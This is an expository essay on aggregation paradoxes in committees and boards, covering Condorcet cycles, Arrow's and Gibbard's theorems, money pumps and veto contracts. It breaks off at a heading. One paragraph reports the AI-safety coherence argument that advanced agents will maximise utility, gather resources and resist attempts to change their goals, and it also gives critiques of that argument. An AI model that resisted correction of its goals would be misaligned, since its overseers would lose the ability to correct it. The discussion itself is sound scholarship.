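# Aggregation Paradoxes and Coherence Tests for Committees, Legislatures and Boards

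## Background: what a coherence test is and how a majority can fail one

An aggregation paradox occurs when a group combines its members' consistent opinions by a reasonable rule and gets an inconsistent result. The best-known example comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a majority can prefer one proposal to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Committees, legislatures, courts and company boards all decide by counting votes, so the problem can arise in any of them. Social choice theorists, who study collective decisions, have worked on resolving or bypassing it ever since.

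Aggregation paradoxes matter to anyone who treats an institution as a single agent. Talking about what a firm or a government wants assumes that its decisions are consistent with one another. A coherence test is a condition that a chooser's decisions must meet for an observer to describe them as the pursuit of one consistent goal.

### Preferences and utility

Roughly, a chooser prefers A to B if they would take A when offered the two. Preferences are complete if, for every pair of options, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if a chooser who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also finds A at least as good as C. Voting theory normally assumes that voters' preferences have both properties, as Miller does in *Complexities of Majority Voting* (2015).

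Given a complete, transitive ranking of a short list of options, one can assign each option a number, with higher numbers for better options and equal numbers for ties. This assignment is a utility function, and picking the best available option means picking the one with the highest number. No such assignment is possible if the preferences form a cycle, because if the chooser prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the number for A must be larger than itself.

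Choices under risk need two more conditions. Independence requires that someone who prefers X to Y also prefers a given chance of X to the same chance of Y, when the rest of the gamble is identical. Continuity requires that, if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a chooser meets all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that the chooser always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of p(o) × u(o) over its possible outcomes o, where p(o) is the probability of o. If A has utility 10, B has 6 and C has 0, a coin toss between A and C has expected utility 5, so the chooser prefers B.

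### The money pump and the argument from coherence

The usual argument for these conditions is that breaking them leaves the chooser worse off. Donald Davidson, J.C.C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes made this argument in 1955 with a story quoted in Levy (2014), *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*. Mr S. may become a full professor at $5,000 (A), an associate professor at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professor at $6,000 (C). He prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The department head moves him from C to B for $25 and from B to A for another $25, then points out that Mr S. would rather have C. A third $25 payment returns him to C, $75 poorer, and the head can repeat the cycle, which is called a money pump.

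Mr S. judged each trade as if it were his last. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls this myopic choice and grants that a chooser who knows all the offers in advance can escape the simple pump. He then rearranges the offers so that even this chooser loses money. The chooser holds A and is first offered A-minus, which is A less a small fee. A chooser who declines can swap A for B, and one who declines that too can swap A for C. Reasoning backwards, the chooser would take C over A at the last offer, so the middle offer is a choice between B and C, and the chooser would take B. The opening offer is therefore a choice between A-minus and B. A chooser who prefers A to B by more than the fee takes A-minus, even though refusing every offer would have left them with A without the fee.

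Writers on AI safety have built a larger argument on this kind of example. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) sets out the argument and then attacks it. Proponents argue that an agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies, meaning strategies worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. They say that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not do that, and so will act as maximisers of expected utility. They usually add that such agents will look goal-directed, gather resources and resist attempts to change their goals. A parallel argument about institutions replaces "artificial agent" with "successful corporation".

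Thornley objects that no theorem supports the opening premise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result assumes the four conditions and does not concern dominated strategies. Money-pump arguments are meant to provide the missing support, but they rest on assumptions that may be false, especially in the case of completeness. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes more modestly that there is some pressure towards coherence but no guarantee that a system will become coherent. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents coherence theorems as one answer to why agents would maximise expected utility, though it counts the assumption of unlimited computing power as a serious drawback.

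Rohin Shah objects to the inference from maximising a utility function to having a goal. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* reconstructs his argument as follows: any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function does not imply having a goal. For example, a committee that settled every question by drawing lots would maximise the function that gives 1 to the exact series of lots it drew and 0 to everything else. Katja Grace explains the consequence in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*: a notion of goal-directedness that fits every possible behaviour cannot imply danger.

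A coherence test is therefore informative only once someone has fixed what counts as an option. Levy borrows an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, home to Rome, and mountaineering to home, because staying at home looks cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. The cycle disappears if "home instead of Rome" and "home instead of the mountains" are two different options. But if options could always be split this way, nobody could ever fail the test. Gustafsson's rule is to treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. An observer of a committee needs a similar rule. Otherwise, a bill that passed over one rival could count as a different option from the same bill passed over another, and every voting record would pass the test.

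### Three voters and a cycle

Condorcet's paradox needs only three voters and three options.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | B | C |
| Second choice | B | C | A |
| Third choice | C | A | B |

Each voter has a complete and transitive ranking. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority, treated as a single chooser, therefore has the same preferences as Mr S. No option is a Condorcet winner, meaning one that beats every other option in a head-to-head vote.

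Three different majorities are at work here, and as Miller points out, no voter belongs to all of them. Nobody has changed their mind or contradicted themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* locates the loss in the act of combining: each voter has a best option to choose, and the majority has none. (The economist Kenneth Arrow, after whom the theorem takes its name, proved that the difficulty reaches well beyond majority rule.)

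In *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples*, Edward imagines three islanders voting on whether to die by snake bite, drowning or arrow. Their majority preferences form a cycle, and Edward finds nothing irrational in this, since each islander's ranking is coherent and the voting rule is fair. That seems right about the islanders, but it does not give the group anything to maximise.

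### The five tests

Coherence in a group comes down to five tests.

1. No cycles: the group does not choose A over B, B over C and C over A, or go round any longer loop.
2. No unexplained gaps in ranking: of any two options the group ranks one higher or treats them as equally good, unless it has some steady reason for leaving them unranked.
3. No contradictory judgments: all the propositions that the group accepts can be true together.
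4. No reversal of plans with the mere passage of time: the group carries out what it decided earlier, unless it has learned something or its circumstances have changed.
5. No outcome that every member ranks below an available one.

A gap in a ranking is easy to confuse with a tie. Thornley distinguishes them by making one option slightly better. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gains an eleventh. Someone who cannot rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to rank them when a dollar is added to the egg. Likewise, a board has a gap if it deadlocks over two building sites and stays deadlocked after one seller lowers the price slightly. Whether gaps harm a chooser is disputed.

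List (2013), in *Notes to Social Choice Theory*, remarks that one may define consistency relative to a side constraint such as a legal doctrine. Suppose the doctrine is that anyone who breaks a valid contract owes damages. A court that finds a valid contract and a breach, but rules that no damages are owed, then contradicts itself, although pure logic allows that combination. Majority voting can produce this result even when each judge is consistent, a pattern that scholars call the discursive dilemma.

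A group fails the test on plans if it reverses a plan when nothing but the date has changed. For example, a board might vote in January to spend its June surplus on roof repairs, then pay the money out as bonuses in June. The board fails the test unless it learned something relevant in the meantime, such as that the roof was sound. Turnover makes the test harder to apply, because a board with new members can reverse itself even though no past or present member has changed their mind.

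Majority voting can choose an option that every member likes less than another available option, even though a unanimous preference is the largest possible majority. Miller gives an example, relettered here to match the table above. It adds a fourth option, D, which each voter ranks immediately below C. The committee votes between C and B, then between the winner and A, then between that winner and D. B beats C, A beats B, and D beats A because voters 2 and 3 both rank D above A. The committee therefore adopts D, although all three members prefer C, which was in the first vote.

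### Sincere and sophisticated voting

The voters in that example behaved like Mr S., taking each vote as it came. This is sincere (or myopic) voting, in which a member votes at each step for the option he or she prefers. In sophisticated voting, which Miller calls strategic, a member votes according to the final result each choice will lead to. Miller calls this method "look ahead and reason back".

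Sincere and sophisticated voting can produce different winners from the same preferences. Suppose the committee votes on the original three options, with A against B first and the winner against C. Sincere voters choose A over B and then C over A, so C wins. Sophisticated voters see that A would lose to C in the final vote and that B would beat C, so they treat the opening vote as a choice between C and B. Voter 1 likes A best but votes for B, because choosing A would lead to C, voter 1's last choice. Voter 2 also votes for B, and B wins. Sophisticated voters also end up with B on the four-option agenda, so the committee does not adopt D.

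This kind of foresight requires voters to know one another's preferences, or at least which option would win each later vote, and Miller doubts that people can manage the calculation once the options multiply. It also doesn't remove the cycle, since a majority still prefers A to the winning B. And it makes the record harder to interpret, because the minutes would show voter 1 supporting B against A, although that voter prefers A. Even when everyone votes sincerely, a committee that works through three options in this way holds two votes and never compares the third pair, so, as Miller observes, the voting cannot reveal a cycle.

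### Members, rules and the goals of the body

There are three separate questions about a collective body: whether its members are rational, whether its decision rule yields consistent choices, and whether it has goals of its own. Social choice theory mostly assumes that the members are rational, meaning that each has a complete and transitive ranking of the options. Real people do not always have such rankings. In *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists Buchanan and Tullock acknowledged that experiments on transitivity had produced mixed results, but they kept the assumption because they thought no theory of human organisation could do without it.

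The question about the rule is mathematical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines an aggregation rule as a function that assigns a collective decision to every possible combination of votes. Majority rule and dictatorship are both such functions. A dictatorship never produces cyclic preferences unless the dictator's own preferences are cyclic. Consistent output therefore doesn't prove that a body has goals of its own, because under a dictatorship the goals are the dictator's.

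Scholars disagree about whether groups have goals. Buchanan and Tullock held that unless one thinks of society as a kind of organism, there is no reason to expect group decisions to serve any particular end, because they result from applying agreed rules to individual choices. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, takes the opposite view of firms, courts and states. He argues that an agent needs representations of how things are, representations of how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. If social scientists cannot explain an organisation's behaviour without ascribing these to it, they have provisional grounds for thinking it has them, however much its members quarrel. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds a requirement for goal-directedness in general, a persistent state that tracks what the agent has chosen to value. In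 an institution, a charter or a standing budget might serve as that state.

List's criterion concerns an organisation's behaviour as a whole. A legislature whose majority preferences cycle over versions of one tax bill could still satisfy it, if ascribing aims to the legislature explains most of what it does. But no single utility function can represent the legislature's preferences over those versions.

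## Theorems on majority cycles and the money pump

Arrow's theorem of 1951 limits how far a committee can escape Condorcet's cycle by changing its voting rule. With three or more options, no rule for turning members' rankings into a group ranking can meet all five of Arrow's conditions, each of which seems mild.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked which rule a group could adopt before knowing what its members want. The rule takes one ranking from each member, with ties allowed, and returns a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Arrow's conditions on the rule in their standard modern form.

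1. Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings. There are 13 ways to rank three options if ties count, so a three-member board needs a rule that covers 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 combinations.
2. Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, never a cycle.
3. Weak Pareto: if every member prefers X to Y, the group ranking puts X above Y.
4. Non-dictatorship: there is no member whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows, whatever the others want.
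5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how the members rank X and Y.

Majority voting fails only the social ordering condition. The Borda count, which gives two points to each member's first choice and one to the second, always produces a ranking but violates independence. Under the three rankings in Condorcet's table (ABC, BCA and CAB), every option gets three points. If the voters change their rankings to BAC, CAB and BCA, each voter can still rank A and C in the same order as before, but A drops to two points while C stays at three. C now ranks above A instead of tying with it.

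The conditions conflict because of rankings like those in Condorcet's table. Call a set of members decisive if, for any options X and Y, the group ranks X above Y whenever everyone in the set does, however the other members rank them. By weak Pareto, the whole board is decisive. Now take any decisive set with at least two members, split it into a Red camp and a Blue camp, and call everyone outside it Green. Let Red rank the options ABC, Blue BCA and Green CAB. Red and Blue both rank B above C, so the group does too. If the group also ranks A above C, Red has prevailed on that pair against everyone else. If it doesn't, it ranks C at least as high as A, so by transitivity it ranks B above A. Only Blue ranks them that way, so Blue has prevailed on that pair against everyone else.

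A camp that prevails on one pair prevails on every pair. Suppose Red prevailed on A over C. Let Red rank the options ACB, and let everyone else put C on top, with A and B below it in any order. The group ranking still puts A above C, by independence, and C above B, by weak Pareto. It must therefore put A above B, however the other members rank those two. Repeating this step with other options makes Red decisive on every pair. A decisive set of two or more members therefore always contains a smaller decisive set, and repeated reduction leaves one decisive member, who is a dictator.

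Cycles can occur even when a larger majority is required. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz constructs a cycle of a hundred options from a hundred rankings, with each option ranked above the next in 99 of them. The rankings represent one person's criteria, but the arithmetic is the same for voters. With twelve directors and twelve options, each step of a cycle could have the support of eleven directors.

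### Single-peaked preferences

The main way to avoid majority cycles is to give up unrestricted domain. In 1948 Duncan Black showed that majority voting produces no cycles if the members' preferences are single-peaked. This means that the options can be arranged in a line, such as budgets from low to high, so that each member has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction.

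To see why this helps, suppose an odd number of voters are lined up by their favourite budgets. The middle voter and everyone who wants less will support the middle voter's favourite against any higher budget, and the middle voter and everyone who wants more will support it against any lower one. Both groups are majorities, so this budget is a Condorcet winner. The same reasoning applies to any three budgets taken by themselves, so no three can form a cycle if the voters have no ties in their rankings.

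With three options, preferences are single-peaked if the options can be lined up so that nobody ranks the middle one last. In Condorcet's table, each option comes last for one of the voters, so no such order exists. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow’s Theorem*, leaves showing this to readers as an exercise. If A, B and C are a low, a middling and a high budget, only voter 3 ranks the middling budget last, preferring the high one and then the low one. If voter 3 ranked them CBA instead, B would beat both others and C would beat A.

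Arrow accepted that a rule need only cover preferences that could arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with selfish people dividing a pie, who will never vote to have less for themselves. But not every restriction removes the cycles. Suppose three selfish directors are dividing a bonus pool of $100,000. A split of 50, 50 and 0 (in thousands) loses to 60, 0 and 40, because directors 1 and 3 gain. That split loses to 0, 45 and 55, because directors 2 and 3 gain. Directors 1 and 2 would then vote to return to the original split. Black's condition suits questions about how much of something to have, but not questions about how to divide it among the voters. How often real groups satisfy the condition is an empirical matter.

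### A money pump against a board

A board whose majority preferences form a cycle can lose money in the same way as Mr S. Suppose the three voters in Condorcet's table are members of a board choosing between three sites for its headquarters. Each member values their first choice at 6, their second at 3 and their third at 0, and pays a fee of 1 for every switch. The board owns site A, and an agent offers it C, then B, then A again. The table shows what each member gains or loses from each switch, including the fee.

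| Offer | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap A for C | −7 | +2 | +2 | Passes 2–1 |
| Swap C for B | +2 | +2 | −7 | Passes 2–1 |
| Swap B for A | +2 | −7 | +2 | Passes 2–1 |
| Total | −3 | −3 | −3 | |

The board is back at site A and every member is 3 worse off. Each member was on the winning side in two votes but lost more in the other vote than they had gained in those two.

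Arrow doubted that it makes sense to add one person's utility to another's. The objection to this result doesn't depend on adding utilities, because all three members would have preferred to refuse every offer. The board therefore fails the test that rules out any outcome every member ranks below an available alternative. The agent can charge each member any fee below 3 per switch, since a member who votes for a switch gains 3 from it before the fee.

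### Can foresight stop the pump?

These members voted sincerely. The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that nobody has to be so short-sighted, because someone who sees where the trades are leading can refuse one and stop the pump.

Sophisticated voters bear Schick out if the offers are fixed in advance. Suppose the members know one another's values, and know that the agent will offer C, B and A once each, in that order, whatever the board owns at the time. They reason backwards:

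- At the last offer, a board that owns B would accept A, with members 1 and 3 in favour. A board that owns C would refuse A, because members 2 and 3 prefer C.
- At the middle offer, a board that owns C can keep it, having paid 1, or take B and end up with A, having paid 3. Members 2 and 3 vote to keep C.
- At the opening offer, taking C therefore means keeping it. Refusing C means keeping A, since a board that owns A would also refuse B, which would only lead back to A at a cost of 2. Members 2 and 3 vote for C.

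The board takes C, refuses B and pays once. Members 2 and 3 are each 2 better off than at the start, so the agent has sold a majority something it wanted. Rabinowicz proves a similar result for an individual with cyclic preferences: if a refusal ends the offers, a sophisticated chooser always stops trading before completing the cycle.

Rabinowicz then changes the set-up so that foresight no longer helps. The agent still makes three offers, but repeats any offer that the board refuses. At the last offer, a majority will accept the next site in the cycle, whichever site the board owns. Refusing the middle offer would leave the board one step further back, and a majority always prefers to be one step further on, so the members expect to accept both later offers. If they also accept the opening offer, they end with A at a cost of 3. If they refuse it, they end with B at a cost of 2. Member 1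 compares 3 with 1 and member 3 compares 0 with −2, so both vote to accept, even though this moves the board to C, the site member 1 likes least. The board therefore pays three times, although every member foresaw this outcome.

In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty finds a weak point in this argument. To reason backwards, the members must predict what the board would do after refusing the opening offer. But rational members would not have refused it, so a board that had done so would have reason to doubt that its members would vote rationally from then on. Dougherty points out that a three-step pump has the same problem, which Rabinowicz had thought it avoided.

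Dougherty's own pump requires no predictions. In a version for this example, the board owns one plot at each of the three sites, and each member values a plot the same regardless of what else the board owns. The agent offers to swap the plot at A for a second one at C, then a plot at C for one at B, and then a plot at B for one at A. Each swap is worth +2 to two members however the other votes turn out, so all three pass. The board ends up with the plots it started with and 3 less per member.

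Dougherty admits that the argument doesn't cover choices that cannot be split up, such as the location of a single headquarters, and that it assumes one decision doesn't influence the next. That assumption is strong for a board, where the loser of one vote can retaliate in the next or propose a deal. For example, if all three members agreed to reject all three swaps, each would save 3.

Johan Gustafsson answered Schick differently in 2013, in an argument that Levy reports. Gustafsson removes the swindler and has Mr S. choose once from all three options. Whichever he takes, he prefers one of the others. Levy replies that preferences between pairs don't settle what someone prefers when all three options are available, and that Mr S. could pick at random or consider the wider context. This reply works better for a person than for a board. If the members' rankings stay the same and the board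 picks A from the full list, two members still prefer C to A and can propose it at the next meeting.

Gustafsson's later pump, in which the opening offer is A less a fee, also works on the board. Suppose the board can pay 1 per member to close the question and keep A. If it declines, it can swap A for B, and if it declines that too, it can swap A for C, each at the usual cost. As with Mr S., declining the first offer would lead to B, which here costs the same as keeping A, so members 1 and 3 vote to pay. The board thus pays to keep what it already had, and the agent never has to repeat an offer. This pump also depends on reasoning backwards, so Dougherty's doubt applies to it.

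Schick is therefore right about the simple pump, but foresight doesn't protect a board in general. The board could instead choose a plan and stick to it, which the philosopher Ned McClennen calls resolute choice. But majority preferences over the plans form a cycle too. One majority prefers moving to C and stopping there over staying at A, another prefers going on to B over stopping at C, and a third prefers staying at A over ending at B. The board needs some way other than majority vote to pick a plan, such as drawing lots. Rabinowicz notes that many writers regard all the options in Condorcet's cycle as equally worthy of choice, and on that view a lottery would be reasonable.

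### Does a group have preferences to be irrational about?

Rabinowicz doesn't conclude that cyclic preferences are irrational, since an attitude can be well founded and still cost its owner money. James Buchanan went further and denied that groups can be rational or irrational at all. His *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets* (1954) criticised Arrow for expecting groups to have a property that belongs to individual choice. Buchanan wrote that voting rests on a philosophy of individualism "which presumes no social utility" (quoted in DBx, 2017, *Quotation of the Day*). On this view, a majority cycle among three people shows only that they disagree. In *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, Buchanan and Tullock added that even if a change of rules could make group decisions orderly, there is no reason to think this would be desirable.

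Buchanan's objection answers the charge of irrationality, but a group can still lose money. Rabinowicz describes a married couple with common assets, which either spouse may trade. The wife ranks Y first, X second and Z third, while the husband prefers Z to Y. A trader sells the wife Y for X, sells the husband Z for Y, and sells the wife X for Z, taking a fee each time. The couple end up poorer even though neither spouse has cyclic preferences, and this result doesn't require the marriage to have preferences of its own. The pump also doesn't require voting, so a company in which two departments can both commit the same budget could lose money in the same way.

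Arrow responded to Buchanan in the 1963 edition of his book by giving a different reason for wanting a group ranking. A ranking makes the final choice independent of the path taken to it. The economist Charles Plott developed the idea in 1973. Suppose a committee divides its options into smaller sets, chooses from each set, and then chooses among the winners. The procedure is path independent if every way of dividing the options leads to the same result. If a committee with Condorcet's preferences starts with A against B and B against C, the winners are A and B, and it then chooses A. If it starts with A against C and B against C, the winners are C and B, and it then chooses B. Starting with A against B and A against C leads to C.

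This reason doesn't require a group mind, because people who care only about individuals can still object to a procedure in which the order of business, and so whoever sets it, determines the result. Path dependence also makes it harder for an observer to infer an institution's goals, since the choice of A may show only how someone grouped the votes. Plott found that path independence requires slightly less than a full ranking, because only strict preference must be transitive, not indifference. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that this relaxation helps very little, since the only rules it allows under Arrow's other conditions give every member of some group a veto.

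Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, agree with Buchanan that societies hardly have preferences, and they defend some cyclic choices. They accept that transitivity is a compelling requirement but deny that it always overrides others. A group may have ethical reasons for deciding by majority, and occasional cycles may be worth accepting, especially since Arrow's theorem implies that every alternative rule also has faults. A majority vote also justifies a choice between otherwise evenly matched options, where people often find a lottery politically or morally unacceptable.

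Bar-Hillel and Margalit hold boards to a stricter standard. Directors who set policy only to improve the company's finances, or doctors choosing a treatment for one patient, are acting for a single beneficiary with one utility function to maximise, so perhaps their choices should meet the standards for an individual. This seems the right place to limit Buchanan's objection. Directors who share a goal but still produce a cycle have failed to pool what they know about how to reach it, whereas citizens who want different things may have no common goal. Real boards fall between these cases, since directors may also pursue their own interests or those of the shareholders who appointed them.

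Individuals can produce cycles by the same mechanism. Bar-Hillel and Margalit recount a 1954 experiment in which Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between pairs of imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Seventeen students chose in a cycle, all in the direction that a majority vote among the three qualities would produce. The other 45 ranked the partners consistently, 21 of them by intelligence alone. People who notice such a cycle in their own choices can usually remove it by deciding how much wealth they would trade for looks. A board can't trade off its members' wishes in this way unless the members agree on how to weigh them. Philosophers still dispute whether even an individual's preferences must be transitive. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022) argues that transitivity is required only in some cases.

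### What a pump needs in practice

A money pump needs someone to keep making offers, but that person need not intend any harm. This is a reply to the objection, which Levy mentions, that swindlers are too rare to matter. Dougherty suggests imagining a kindly ice-cream seller who takes a token fee for giving customers the flavour they want. Similarly, a company that keeps changing its plans loses money to lawyers, architects and removal firms, even if they all give honest service.

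The pump also requires its victims to pay from a common fund. In the board's pump, the member who votes against a switch still pays for it and receives no compensation for the worse site. If the values are sums of money, requiring the winners to compensate the loser would block every switch, because the two winners together gain 4 and the loser loses 7. Similarly, the married couple would be safe if each spouse could trade only their own property.

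Finally, the board must be free to reopen old decisions. Suppose it cannot return to a site it has given up or turned down. Sincere voters move from A to C and from C to B, then stop because A is ruled out. They have paid twice, but member 2 is better off than at the start, so the result is no longer worse for everyone. Sophisticated voters see that accepting C would lead to B at a cost of 2, so members 1 and 3 vote to stay at A and pay nothing.

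But the result of such a rule may be arbitrary. Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that if a committee eliminates each option as soon as it loses a vote, the order of the votes can determine which one survives. The chair can make B win by putting A against C first. The board with the rule against reopening keeps site A only because it already owned A. If it had started with B and received offers of A and then C, the same members with the same rankings would have kept B.

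## Theorems on committees whose members hold vetoes

Requiring every member to agree to a change also stops the money pump. With Condorcet's three rankings, each of the agent's offers would move the board to a site that one member likes less than the current one. That member vetoes the offer, so the board stays at its current site and pays nothing.

Unanimity never produces a cycle if the members' own rankings are transitive. If everyone prefers A to B and B to C, then everyone prefers A to C, so nobody would vote for C over A. But the rule leaves many pairs of options unranked. *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness* (Duddy and Piggins, 2016) gives an example with three people, relettered here.

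| | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | A | B | A |
| Member 2 | B | B | A |
| Member 3 | A | C | A |
| Unanimous choice | None | None | A |

This committee prefers A to C but cannot rank B against either of them, so its choices depend on where it starts. It will not switch from B to A or from A to B. No single utility function fits these preferences. Treating unranked pairs as ties doesn't help, because A would then tie with B and B with C, so A would have to tie with C, but all three members prefer A to C.

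### Gibbard's oligarchy theorem

Schick proposed relaxing Arrow's conditions so that only a group's strict preferences must be transitive. Gibbard worked out in 1969–70 why this leads to vetoes, and published the proof decades later in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (Gibbard 2014). He proves that every rule that meets the relaxed conditions is a "liberum veto oligarchy" (*liberum veto* is Latin for "free veto"). A fixed set of people gets its way whenever its members are unanimous, and any issue that divides them ends in a tie.

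The argument for Arrow's theorem in the previous section needs only a small change to show why. Take a decisive set that contains no smaller decisive set. Call one of its members Blue, the other members Red and everyone outside the set Green. As before, Red ranks the options ABC, Blue BCA and Green CAB, and the group puts B above C. If the group also put A above B, it would have to put A above C. Only Red ranks A above C, so Red would be a smaller decisive set, which contradicts the assumption. The group therefore does not put A above B, even though everyone except Blue prefers A to B. Under Arrow's full conditions the group would have to put B above A, as Blue does, but here Blue only blocks the opposite ranking. The same reasoning applies to each member of the set, and further steps extend the veto to every pair of options.

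This argument does not require the group to rank every pair. Duddy and Piggins report a matching theorem that John Weymark proved in 1984. If the group's ranking must be fully transitive but can be incomplete, the group still has an oligarchy, and when the oligarchs disagree, the options are unranked instead of tied. If the ranking must be both fully transitive and complete, the group has a dictator, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as an oligarchy of one.

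Gibbard did not think any of this escaped Arrow's theorem. A small oligarchy can ignore everyone else, and if everybody is an oligarch, decisions are "paralyzed by the slightest controversy" (quoted in Duddy and Piggins). A companion paper, *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (2014), calls the system "vastly unsatisfactory". Duddy and Piggins try to soften the veto by allowing degrees of group preference, so that the committee in the table prefers A to B to degree two-thirds. One dissenter can then keep the group's preference below full strength but can't reduce it to zero. This describes near-unanimity better, but a board deciding whether to buy a site still needs a rule for turning two-thirds into a decision.

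### A committee that nobody can pump

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued in 2019 that a group whose members hold vetoes can avoid exploitation without maximising a utility function. His main example was a market. Traders accept only deals they like, so nobody can pump money out of them, but the market as a whole has no utility function. The deals it accepts depend on who holds the wealth, which depends on past trades. Suppose one trader is keener on peppers and another on mushrooms. The market will accept 25,000 peppers in exchange for 10,000 mushrooms if the pepper-lover owns nearly everything, but may refuse the same offer at the same prices if the mushroom-lover does.

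Wentworth concluded that any system that has gaps in its preferences but cannot be exploited could be viewed as a committee of utility maximisers who each hold a veto. He changed his mind in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with David Lorell. They argue that a committee with vetoes passes up gains that all its members want. The members therefore have a reason to bargain their vetoes away, and a committee that finishes the bargaining will maximise a utility function.

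### The pizza contract

In the example, John and David must share one pizza and value the toppings as follows.

| Utility | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

John and David have a pizza. Occasionally someone offers to swap it for another, and either of them can veto the swap. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but neither can decide for the pair how anchovy ranks against those two. Duddy and Piggins's table shows the same pattern.

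*Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) assigns a utility function to a unanimity rule, essentially the lowest of the members' utilities. In the pizza example, this function would give pepperoni 2 and anchovy 1, wrongly predicting that the pair will swap anchovy for pepperoni. Such a function may suit a body that compares every proposal with one fixed fallback, but not one whose status quo changes.

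Wentworth and Lorell's remedy is a contract, signed before any offers arrive, in which John gives up his veto on anchovy and David gives up his on pepperoni. The pair would then rank the toppings, from best to worst, as sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. Whether both of them gain depends on how often each swap comes up. Suppose they will get at most one offer, with a 20% chance of being offered anchovy when they hold mushroom and a 60% chance of being offered pepperoni when they hold anchovy. If both give up their vetoes, David expects to gain 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 from the swap to anchovy and lose 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 from the swap to pepperoni, so he would refuse to sign.

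The solution is to randomise. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives his up with probability one-third, settled by a draw as soon as they sign. Each swap now has a 20% chance of happening. The chance of anchovy is unchanged, and 20 percentage points of probability have moved from mushroom to pepperoni.

| Contract | David's expected gain | John's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
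| Both give up their vetoes | −0.2 | +1.0 |
| John gives his up, David does so with probability 1/3 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

Wentworth and Lorell claim that a deal like this exists whenever a group ranks one option above another and cannot rank some third option against either. If no three options fit this pattern, treating the group's unranked pairs as ties gives a consistent utility function. On this argument, members will keep finding reasons to renegotiate until the group can be described as maximising a utility function.

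The contract in effect decides how much each member counts. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a group and its members all maximise expected utility, and the group respects unanimous preferences, the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. With a weight of one-third for John and two-thirds for David, pepperoni and anchovy both score 7/3 and mushroom scores 4/3. A pair with those weights would always swap mushroom for anchovy and would be indifferent between anchovy and pepperoni, so the randomised contract matches its preferences exactly. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) covers groups with incomplete preferences, which have a set of utility functions, each a weighted sum, and have not settled on one.

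### Soares's case for signing

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who talked Wentworth out of his earlier view, thinks competent members will always find some such deal. Suppose a market consists of Alice and Bob. One offer would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms. Another would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. If they accepted both, Bob would have as many mushrooms as before and Alice would have two more peppers. She could give one to Bob, and each would have gained a pepper.

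Soares argues that clever people who want peppers will find a way to get them, even if something prevents side payments. Suppose Alice and Bob know that they will face one of two equally likely offers. In one, Alice gains a million dollars and Bob loses one dollar. In the other, Bob gains the million and Alice loses the dollar. They can agree in advance to accept whichever offer comes, which makes both far better off on average.

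Soares grants that the members' utilities alone don't determine which deal they will reach, because they also need some shared idea of a fair split. He also grants that many existing systems are worse at collecting sure gains than at avoiding money pumps, such as the bacteria and the financial markets full of poorly coordinated traders that Wentworth had pointed to. The argument is therefore mainly about how capable members would eventually behave, and a committee might be far from behaving that way.

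### What can prevent a deal

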